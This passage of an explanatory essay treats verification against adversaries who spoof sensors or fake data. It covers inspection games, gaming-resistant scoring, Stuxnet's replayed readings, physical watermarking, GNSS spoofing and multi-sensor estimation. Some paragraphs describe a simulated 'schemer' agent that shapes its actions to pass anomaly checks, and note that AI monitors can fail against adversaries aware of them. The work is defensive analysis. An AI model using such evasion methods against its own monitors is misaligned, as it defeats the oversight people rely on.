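For example, if d is 6, b is 4 and f is 1, a procedure with a 10% false-alarm rate deters violations as long as it misses no more than 39% of them. The inspectors choose the lowest false-alarm rate that satisfies the condition. The state then complies, and the inspectors' only remaining loss comes from false alarms.

Committing to an announced checking rate does not always benefit the inspector. In Avenhaus's ticket model, with a fare of 3, a fine of 60 and a cost of 1 per check, the operator earns 2.95 per passenger in the mixed equilibrium, where a few people dodge the fare. If it commits to checking slightly more than 5% of passengers, nobody dodges, but it still earns 2.95, because the fines in the mixed equilibrium already made up for the lost fares. Commitment helps the verifier in the sensor example because no fine makes up for the damage from a missed attack.

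An inspector with a fixed number of visits to spread over a period also risks running out of them. In *Recursive inspection games*, von Stengel (2016) shows that an inspector who leads can use the same randomized schedule as one who doesn't, but the other side responds differently. Under leadership it complies as long as inspections remain, instead of sometimes violating the rules. This protection ends with the last visit, so an inspector should be slow to make that visit.

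### Why the best rule uses the data less

The committed verifier inspects readings it has good reason to believe, so it deliberately relies on the sensor less than the evidence justifies. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show that this is a general feature of decisions based on data people can manipulate.

One of their examples is a search engine ranking websites. Each site has a true relevance η (eta), which the search engine wants its ranking score y to match. Its owner also has some skill at gaming the rankings, γ (gamma). The search engine sees only a measure x of the site's text and metadata, and sets

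y = βx + β₀

where β is the weight it puts on the data and β₀ is a constant that corrects the average. The more the ranking depends on x, the more the owners inflate it:

x = η + mβγ

Here m measures how easy the data are to manipulate. The search engine's loss is the average squared difference between y and η.

If every owner had the same gaming skill, all sites would inflate x by the same amount and the search engine could subtract it. But skill varies, so a high x may come from a relevant site or from an owner who is good at gaming. Increasing β makes the second explanation more likely.

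Suppose that m is 1 and that relevance and gaming skill are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. A naive search engine studies the data before using them for ranking, when nobody has a reason to manipulate them, and finds that the right weight is 1. Once it uses that weight, owners start gaming, and the new data support a weight of only 0.5. When it switches to 0.5, gaming declines and the data support 0.8. In general, data produced under a weight of β support a weight of 1/(1 + β²). Unlike the replies in the sensor game, these weights converge, in this case to 0.68. At this fixed point, the rule is the best response to the data it produces.

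| Weight on the data | Loss because the data are less informative | Loss from not making the best use of them | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the data) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 (best committed rule) | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 (fixed point) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| 1 (naive) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The best committed weight lies between 0 and the fixed point of 0.68. At 0.68 the search engine already makes the best use of the data it has, so lowering the weight slightly barely worsens its use of that data. The same change immediately reduces gaming and makes the data more informative. Lowering the weight too far would waste good information.

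Under this rule's committed weight of 0.59, owners do less gaming, and the cleaner data then support a weight of 0.74. A search engine that switched to 0.74 would be better off until the owners reacted, when its loss would rise to 0.37. More careful reasoning about each new batch of data leads back to the fixed point, so the search engine can do better only by keeping the weight below what the data support.

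The gain in this example is modest. When relevance and gaming skill are uncorrelated, the best committed weight is at least about 79% of the fixed-point weight, however easy the data are to manipulate. The gain can be much larger when relevance and gaming skill are strongly negatively correlated, for instance if sellers who buy fake reviews also tend to have the worst products.

A decision-maker in a competitive market may be unable to commit to underusing a signal. Frankel and Kartik note that a bank that deliberately underused credit scores would lose out to banks that used them fully. Their result also depends on the decision-maker not valuing gaming skill. A college might want students who are good at preparing for tests, and if it values this enough, it should put more weight on the scores than it would at the fixed point.

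Using the data less does not always mean being more suspicious. In *Testing under Information Manipulation*, Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun study a manager who hires a candidate if a test score reaches a pass mark set in advance. Fit and unfit candidates can both work to raise their scores. If the pass mark mainly affects how hard unfit candidates try to disguise themselves, the manager should set it higher than the evidence justifies when most candidates are unfit, and lower when most are fit. When the pass mark is already low, lowering it further makes unfit candidates put in less effort, so their scores are easier to tell apart from those of fit candidates. If the pass mark mainly affects how hard fit candidates try to prove themselves, both recommendations reverse.

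### Designing a test that people will try to fake

A verifier that can redesign the test has more options than one that can only decide how much to trust it. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) look for the best test when the person taking it can secretly falsify the inputs. One of their examples is car emissions testing, where manufacturers have installed "defeat devices" that make a vehicle run cleaner during the test.

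Each car has a score for how far it is on the right side of the legal standard. A car that scores 0 just complies, and one with a negative score breaks the law. Approval is worth 1 to the manufacturer. Faking a better score costs more the further the fake score is from the true one. In one of the paper's examples, the scores are spread evenly from −3 to 2, and faking an improvement of d costs g × d/(1 + d), where g sets how expensive falsification is.

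If g is 2, the regulator can get every decision right by moving the pass mark from 0 to 1. Faking a pass for a car that scores exactly 0 would then cost the manufacturer 1, which is all that approval is worth. Faking one for a car that scores below 0 would cost more, so nobody fakes a pass for an illegal car. Manufacturers of legal cars that score between 0 and 1 fake their results, and the regulator wants them to, because those cars deserve approval. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification and show that the best test always relies on it.

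When falsification is cheaper, the regulator has to accept some errors:

| Cost multiplier g | Pass mark | Legal cars approved | Illegal cars approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | all | none |
| 1.3 | 2 | all | up to 13% of those just below the standard, falling to none at −1.33 |
| 1 | 2 | 80% | up to 13% of those just below the standard, falling to none at −2 |

The regulator randomly approves some illegal cars whose makers honestly report a failing result, just often enough that the makers gain nothing by faking a pass. With g at 1, the regulator also has to reject a fifth of the legal cars. If it approved them all, makers of very dirty cars would find it worthwhile to fake a pass, which would do more harm than rejecting some legal cars.

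In the sensor example, the equivalent concession would be to let a few alarms through without inspection, so that the adversary had less to gain by avoiding them. For each extra 1% of alarms the verifier accepted, it could accept an extra 1% of "clear" readings without provoking any spoofing. But it would lose two and a half times as much by accepting the alarms as it saved on the "clear" readings, because two thirds of the alarms are real attacks.

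Another of their results is more useful to the verifier. A regulator who can commit to the design of the test gains nothing by also committing to how it will use the results, because the regulator will want to follow the results of the best test anyway. The verifier can use the same approach to deal with the temptation to stop checking. Suppose a device reads the sensor and shows staff only "inspect" or "accept". It shows "inspect" for every alarm and for a random two thirds of the "clear" readings. Of the cases marked "inspect", 13.6% are attacks, so skipping an inspection would lose 2.7 on average. Staff therefore have good reason to inspect them all, and would be tempted to skip the "clear" ones only if they could identify them.

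Perez-Richet and Skreta also consider tests that can detect how much falsification has occurred. Such a test should give several grades, and each grade should count for less as the detected falsification increases. Detection helps most when falsification is cheap. If falsification is free, the regulator can learn nothing from a test that doesn't detect it.

### Exploiting a prediction without depending on it

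A verifier may have some idea of what its adversary will do, perhaps because earlier attackers never touched the sensor. Acting on that prediction saves money if it is right but leaves the verifier exposed if it is wrong. Poker programs face the same problem. The best response to one opponent's habits wins the most from that opponent but can lose badly to another. An equilibrium strategy avoids this risk because it is safe against everyone, though it takes little advantage of opponents' mistakes.

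Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling proposed a compromise in 2007, the restricted Nash response. To compute it, a program solves an altered game in which the opponent must follow the predicted strategy with probability p and may otherwise play however it likes. The result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when p is 0 and the best response to the prediction when p is 1. By varying p in two-player Texas Hold'em, they measured how much a strategy won from the predicted opponent against how much it could lose to the worst possible one. Starting from the safest strategy, a program could make a large part of the available gains by accepting only a little extra risk.

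The sensor game offers no such favorable trade-off. Suppose the verifier predicts that the adversary won't spoof but wants to guard against being wrong. Each 10 percentage points it cuts from its inspection rate lower its loss by 0.067 per case if the prediction is right and raise it by 0.105 if the prediction is wrong. These amounts are the same at every inspection rate, so the verifier should trust every "clear" reading if it is more than 61% sure of its prediction and inspect them all otherwise. The verifier has only one decision to adjust, whereas a poker strategy covers a huge number of separate decisions, so a poker program can start with the changes that gain the most for the least risk.

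An adversary that acts in its own interest will not spoof if it can see that the inspection rate is just above two thirds. The verifier's loss is then 0.78, whether or not it predicted the adversary's behavior correctly. Trusting every reading is better only if the verifier is more than 74% sure that the adversary would never spoof, even with no inspections.

### Noticing deception without understanding it

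All these policies require the verifier to know what kind of deception is possible. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence, called ℵ-IPOMDP, for an agent that can't work out what a cleverer opponent is doing. The agent can still notice that the opponent's behaviour doesn't match anything it expected. An IPOMDP is a standard model of an agent that plans while forming beliefs about other agents, and ℵ (aleph) stands for the opponents that the agent's model leaves out.

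They tested the new defence in the ultimatum game from their earlier simulations, where a schemer poses as a random sender and a simple receiver accepts its low offers. Without the defence, the schemer keeps 40% to 70% more than the receiver expects.

The ℵ-mechanism adds two checks, which the receiver applies to each kind of sender it knows about:

- The first asks whether the offers are typical of that kind of sender. For a random sender, each amount should turn up about equally often. For a sender that reacts to refusals, the receiver simulates many possible games and compresses each sequence of offers with gzip, a common program for shrinking files. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones. If the real sequence shrinks much more or much less than the simulated ones, it is suspicious.
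- The second asks whether the receiver's total earnings fall within the range that it would expect with that kind of sender.

If a sender fails either check, the receiver permanently rules out that kind of sender. Once it has ruled out every kind it knows, it abandons its beliefs about the opponent and switches to a fixed defensive policy. In the ultimatum game, it refuses every later offer. This hurts the receiver, but it also deprives the schemer of income, and the schemer can anticipate it.

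The threat works mainly by deterrence. The schemer in these simulations knows exactly how the checks operate and tries to pass them. To do so, it has to vary its offers and let the receiver earn roughly what it would from a random sender. With one choice of settings, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%, even though the receiver hadn't worked out that the sender was a schemer.

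In a second, zero-sum game, the ℵ-mechanism stopped a player's losses to an opponent that reasoned one step further. One player knew which of two payoff tables was in use, while the other had to guess from the first player's moves. The informed player bluffed by moving as if the other table applied. This worked against a simple opponent, but the deeper one saw through the bluff and won 2 points a round. The bluffer couldn't model such an opponent, so it attributed its losses to the other player's random errors. With the ℵ-mechanism, it noticed that the opponent's moves were not typical of a simple player, stopped trying to outguess it, and switched to the move with the best worst case. That happened to be the honest move, and from then on neither side gained anything from the other.

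The method can also raise false alarms. With strict settings, the receiver often mistook a truly random sender for a schemer and cut it off, while looser settings gave real schemers more room to cheat. The best settings depended on the sender, and some combinations cut the receiver's earnings by more than half. Alon and colleagues suggest that an oversensitive mechanism could produce paranoid behaviour even without overly deep reasoning, which was the source of false suspicion in their earlier simulations. The receiver can also mistake a simpler opponent for a deeper one, because it assumes that every opponent it can model is exactly one level below it.

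A verifier could apply the same idea to the sensor by counting alarms. In 200 cases it should see about 27 if nobody spoofs and about 9 if the adversary spoofs every attack. If it switches to inspecting everything whenever it counts fewer than 17, it will switch needlessly about 1% of the time when nobody spoofs and miss an adversary that spoofs every attack about 1% of the time. The verifier can use this rule without knowing how the adversary thinks. An adversary that knows the rule can still spoof a minority of its attacks with little risk of triggering it, but the verifier can reasonably trust "clear" readings as long as that share stays below 39%.

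The rule assumes that attacks remain at 10% of cases. If attackers gave up, the number of alarms would fall to about 10 in 200, almost the same as under wholesale spoofing. The verifier can tell these situations apart by inspecting every case, which soon shows whether attacks were being read as "clear". This fallback is better than the receiver's in the ultimatum game, where refusing every offer ends the relationship and the receiver learns nothing.

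## Testing sensors and monitors that an adversary may spoof

Counting alarms can reveal an adversary that has already started spoofing. But before relying on a sensor, a verifier usually has only an accuracy test. In the running example, testers might send 1,000 staged attacks past the sensor and find that it reads "clear" for 100 of them. With that many attacks, the 10% miss rate is accurate to within about two percentage points.

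But none of the testers tried to fool the sensor, so the 10% applies to attackers who ignore it. Another 1,000 staged attacks of the same kind wouldn't show whether attackers who know the verifier trusts the sensor would push the effective miss rate above the 45% threshold. The false-alarm rate is more dependable, because harmless cases don't adapt to the sensor.

Years of real use without a detected spoof don't show that a sensor is trustworthy either. An adversary may be waiting for higher stakes, and fake readings go unnoticed unless the verifier checks some of the readings that report nothing wrong.

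### What a test report should state

In a better test, people try to fool the sensor. How well they do depends on what they know and how much they can spend, so a miss rate means little unless the report also states both.

The report should first state what the testers knew. Someone who knows only that a scanner exists is a weaker opponent than someone who has bought the same model and practised on it.

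The test report should also state what each fake cost. Suppose the testers fool the sensor every time, but only with equipment that would cost a real adversary 12 points per attack. Spoofing is worth at most 9 points in the running example, so the adversary would lose by doing it. The 100% miss rate would be correct but irrelevant, and a verifier that acted on it would inspect far too much.

The number of attempts also matters. If a fake works 5% of the time, an adversary with one attempt will probably fail, but one that can try 20 times without consequences has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers also have a limited number of attempts. If they try a method 20 times and always fail, it could still work about 14% of the time, and they have learned nothing about methods they didn't think of.

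Finally, the report should give a separate miss rate for each condition, because the overall rate depends on the testers' mix of attacks, and the adversary will choose a mix of its own. For example, if testers stage 90 ordinary attacks and 10 spoofed ones, they will find an overall miss rate of about 19%, which could wrongly suggest that the rate will stay safely below 45% whatever mix the adversary uses.

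*GNSS Spoofing Detection in TDD Networks* (2026) tests a detector for mobile networks whose base stations need closely matched clocks and can take the time from navigation satellites. When a spoofer shifted the time by at least 0.5 nanoseconds per second, the detector caught more than 95% of attacks within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 0.8–0.9%. At 0.1 nanoseconds per second, the clock moved only 30 nanoseconds in five minutes, barely more than the noise, and the detector did poorly. Shifting the clock by one microsecond at that rate would take almost three hours, but an attacker that knows the detector's weakness will go slowly if it has the time.

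The same gap between fixed and adaptive tests arises for monitors of software and AI systems. A phishing filter, which Pawlick and colleagues mention as one kind of deception detector, may do well on last year's phishing messages and worse against people who write new ones to get past it. An AI monitor's score on a fixed set of examples likewise doesn't show how the monitor would perform against an adversary that knows about it.

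### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet worm, aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, shows that readings can mislead operators even when the sensors work. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) reconstructed two different attacks from the code.

The first attack targeted the system that protected the centrifuges from excess pressure. The worm first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop to the control program, so the operators' screens and the alarm software received the recording. While the loop played, the worm closed valves so that gas could flow into the centrifuges but not out. Other equipment normally opened exhaust valves when the pressure rose. Langner thinks the worm disabled that equipment by changing the pressure sensors' calibration, though he is less certain of this step.

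An accuracy test of the pressure sensors would have found nothing wrong, because the worm altered the readings after the sensors produced them. A useful test would have covered the whole path from the sensor to the screen.

The second attack, from 2009, changed the centrifuges' speed. It first raised the speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. About a month later, it slowed the centrifuges almost to a stop and then sped them up again. Langner found that Stuxnet suspended the normal control program during this attack, although many accounts say that it replayed recorded readings here too. With the program suspended, the speeds stored in the controller stayed at their old values, so any screen displaying them would have looked normal. He notes that staff in the hall could have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection.

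The extent of the worm's damage is unclear, partly because outsiders don't know how many controllers it infected. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* describes a major problem between November 2009 and late January 2010 that directly affected at least 11 cascades, or groups of linked centrifuges. But these centrifuges often broke anyway, at rates of up to 10% a year, so a few extra breakdowns were easy to miss. Langner argues that the attackers avoided destroying hundreds at once because engineers would then have found the cause.

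### Physical watermarking

Replaying old readings works because a steadily running plant produces much the same readings from hour to hour. CITRIS's *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* compares the method to intruders playing back old security video.

Many control systems have a detector that compares each reading with the controller's prediction and raises an alarm if the sum of the squared differences gets too large. When an attacker starts replaying recorded readings, they may not match the controller's current estimate. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) shows that the detector will catch any long replay if this mismatch grows, but is useless against replays if the mismatch dies away.

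Physical watermarking is a defence for the second case. The controller adds a small random signal to its commands, for example by opening a valve slightly more or less than necessary. This helps distinguish live readings from a recording, which reflects old random changes instead of the latest ones.

Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, set out the statistical test. For a single sensor, let y be the reading's deviation from its normal level and φ (phi) the deviation that the watermark should cause. The operator knows φ because the controller generated the watermark. Let W be the variance of the ordinary noise and U the variance that the watermark adds. The test compares two hypotheses:

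- The reading is live, so y varies around φ with variance W.
- The reading is a replay, so y is unrelated to φ and varies around 0 with variance W + U.

The detector raises an alarm if

(y − φ)²/W − y²/(W + U) ≥ η

where η (eta) is a threshold that the operator sets according to how many false alarms it will accept.

Suppose W and U are both 1 and the watermark should have raised the reading by 1.5. If the reading is 1.2 above normal, the score is 0.09 − 0.72, or −0.63, which gives no reason for alarm. If the reading is 1 below normal, the score is 6.25 − 0.5, or 5.75. A single reading can mislead, but over many readings the score averages 0 if the readings are live and 2U/W if they are replays.

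A stronger watermark makes a replay easier to detect, but it also disturbs the plant. In the simplest case, each reading is independent of the last and the operator only wants to keep the readings steady. The formulas of Liu, Mo and colleagues then give the following results:

| Watermark variance U, relative to noise W | Increase in the readings' variance | Typical likelihood ratio per replayed reading | Readings needed for odds of 100 to 1, starting from even odds |
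|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | never |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.05 | about 88 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.35 | about 15 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.92 | about 7 |

Without a watermark, replayed readings give the operator no evidence of the replay, however long it lasts. A weak watermark is enough if the operator can wait for 88 readings, but a plant that could fail sooner needs a stronger one.

Liu, Mo and colleagues fix the largest loss of control performance the operator will accept, then look for the watermark that makes replays easiest to detect. In a plant with several inputs, the best design usually puts all the randomness into the one combination of inputs that affects the readings most for a given loss of performance. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) suggests that most research has stayed with one standard family of controllers because adding a watermark doesn't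 change their best settings, which makes the loss easier to calculate.

The watermark has to stay secret. In *Secure Control of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems*, Satchidanandan and Kumar propose a related method that also works against attacks other than replays. A dishonest sensor can't distort its readings significantly without detection, as long as the random signal is hidden from it.

*Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro, 2016) tested a watermark against two attackers in 500 simulations. In the median simulation, the alarm was on for more than 90% of the attack when the attacker only replayed old readings, but for about 20% when the attacker had also learned how the system behaved. Switching the watermark between several kinds of random signal improved detection, especially when the switches were frequent.

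Customs could use the same idea by placing one of three metal shapes, chosen at random, beside each container in the scanner. A stored image of last week's cargo would show the right shape a third of the time. If customs inspects whenever the shape is wrong, a spoofed attack earns the smuggler an average of 10/3 − 3, or 0.33. An unspoofed attack earns 1, so the smuggler has no reason to spoof even if customs trusts every "clear" scan with the right shape. Two shapes would not be enough, because a spoofed attack would then earn an average of 2. This assumes that the smuggler can't learn the shape in time to choose a matching image, so a test should include a smuggler who can.

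### False satellite positions

Signals from navigation satellites are weak and have a predictable structure, so a transmitter on the ground can overpower them with counterfeits. Flight crews usually notice when jamming blocks the signal, but spoofing gives the receiver a false position or time, sometimes without any warning in the cockpit.

Reported incidents and data recorded during flights both show that interference has increased. According to AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*, the 2025 safety report from IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, shows reported spoofing up 193% and reported jamming up 67% compared with 2023. IATA's flight data show 59 losses of the GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 31 in 2022 (Telangana Today, 2026). The flight data don't depend on crews filing reports, but they count lost signals,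 so they can miss successful spoofing.

Reports have the opposite weakness, because a crew can report only what it notices. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* quotes a manager at Honeywell, which sells anti-spoofing equipment, as saying that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reported 6,000 spoofing events in 2024, a quarter of them during approach. He said the true number is believed to be 50 times higher, which would be 300,000, but did not explain the estimate.

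EASA (2026) looks for signs of interference in the positions that aircraft broadcast. If several aircraft in one area suddenly report poor position quality after a long period of good quality, that suggests jamming. An aircraft that appears to move at an impossible speed may indicate spoofing. On 25 November 2026, EASA listed 49 air traffic regions affected by jamming or spoofing over the previous 30 days, with Ankara, Yangon and Lahore at the top. A spoofer that moved the false position gradually would not trigger the speed check.

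Receivers and crews can cross-check a position in several ways:

- Many receivers compare signals from more satellites than they need and warn the crew if the results disagree. This works well against a single faulty satellite, but a spoofer that imitates the whole set consistently can sometimes pass.
- Real signals arrive from all over the sky, so their relative strengths depend on which way the antenna faces. Fake signals from one transmitter lack this variation. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) proposes a check of this kind that needs no special antenna.
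- Crews can compare the satellite position with ground beacons or with an inertial system, which tracks the aircraft's own movements. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025) uses positions from wireless networks and motion sensors in a similar way.

Spoofing can also set off false alarms. EASA asks airlines to report cases in which a false terrain warning made a crew climb steeply without coordinating with air traffic control. AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* adds that the effects can persist, so a crew can't assume its instruments are reliable again after leaving the area.

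Experience from airline flights may make these checks look better than they are. Most spoofers are trying to mislead drones and military aircraft, and airliners happen to be within range. These spoofers have little reason to adapt to an airliner's defences, so the encounters resemble the ordinary accuracy test. The Honeywell manager warned that airlines should also prepare for spoofers who deliberately target their aircraft.

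*Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) simulates an attack that shifts the apparent positions of all the drones in a group together, so the formation still looks right. The detector works because a nearby transmitter is at noticeably different distances from different drones, while the satellites are very far away. The simulations include adaptive attackers, one that optimises its attack against the detector and one that takes over slowly, as well as simpler cases. The strength of the evidence falls with the square of the transmitter's distance and rises with the fourth power of the group's size. A 300-metre group therefore provides about 123 times as much evidence as a 90-metre group, and the spoofer must stay about 11 times as far away to avoid detection.

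### What a second sensor adds

Suppose the verifier in the running example buys a second sensor with the same error rates. If the two fail independently and nobody spoofs, only 1% of attacks get past both. The chance that a case hides an attack is 1.2% after one "clear" reading and 0.12% after two. With spoofing, the value of the second reading depends on whether the same fake fools both sensors:

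| Share of attacks spoofed | Chance of an attack after one "clear" | After two, if the fake fools only the first sensor | After two, if the fake fools both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 39% | 5.0% | 0.55% | 4.6% |
| All | 10.5% | 1.2% | 11.0% |

If the adversary spoofs every attack and each fake fools both sensors, a second "clear" reading makes an attack slightly more likely. The second sensor catches no attacks, but its false alarms rule out some harmless cases, so attacks make up a slightly larger share of the cases that both sensors mark "clear."

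If the fake fools only the first sensor, the chance of an attack stays below 5%, so the verifier can accept every case with two "clear" readings. But an adversary that knows this may fake both. If each fake costs 3, faking both costs 6 and gains the adversary a net 4 when the verifier trusts the result. The verifier can deter this by committing to inspect slightly more than 39% of the cases with two "clear" readings. This lowers its cost to 0.52 per case, from 0.78 under the best committed policy with one sensor. If a single fake costing 3 fools both sensors, the verifier has to inspect about 70% of these cases, and its cost falls only to 0.76.

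An ordinary accuracy test can't show whether an attack would make two sensors fail together, even if their errors have been unrelated for years. For example, *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* notes that in recent incidents false GPS signals also corrupted the inertial navigation system, which measures the aircraft's own movements but relies on GPS for periodic updates. A test should therefore attack one sensor and check whether the other's readings change too.

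### How many corrupted sensors a system can tolerate

A program called a state estimator can combine readings from many sensors to work out the condition of a whole system, such as the temperatures in a plant. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) gives the exact limit on how many corrupted sensors the estimator can tolerate when the readings contain no noise. It can recover the true state despite k corrupted sensors only if the remaining readings would still determine the state after any 2k sensors were removed.

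To see why, suppose two states could each explain the readings with at most k corrupted sensors. At most 2k sensors are corrupted under one explanation or the other. The remaining sensors are uncorrupted under both, so both states must fit their readings. If only one state can fit those readings, the two states must be the same.

No estimator is guaranteed to find the true state once an adversary controls at least half of the sensors, as *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) and *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) point out. If two thermometers in a tank read 20 degrees and two read 30, the readings alone don't show which pair the adversary controls.

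The limit can be much lower when the sensors measure different things. Suppose a plant has three thermometers in one tank and two in another, and the temperatures of the tanks are unrelated. The plant can't tolerate even one corrupted sensor out of the five, because if the two thermometers in the second tank disagree, the other three don't show which one is wrong.

The limit also applies to the number of corrupted sensors rather than the number of spoofing acts. A ship with three satellite receivers and two other independent ways of finding its position has five sensors, but one transmitter can corrupt all three receivers.
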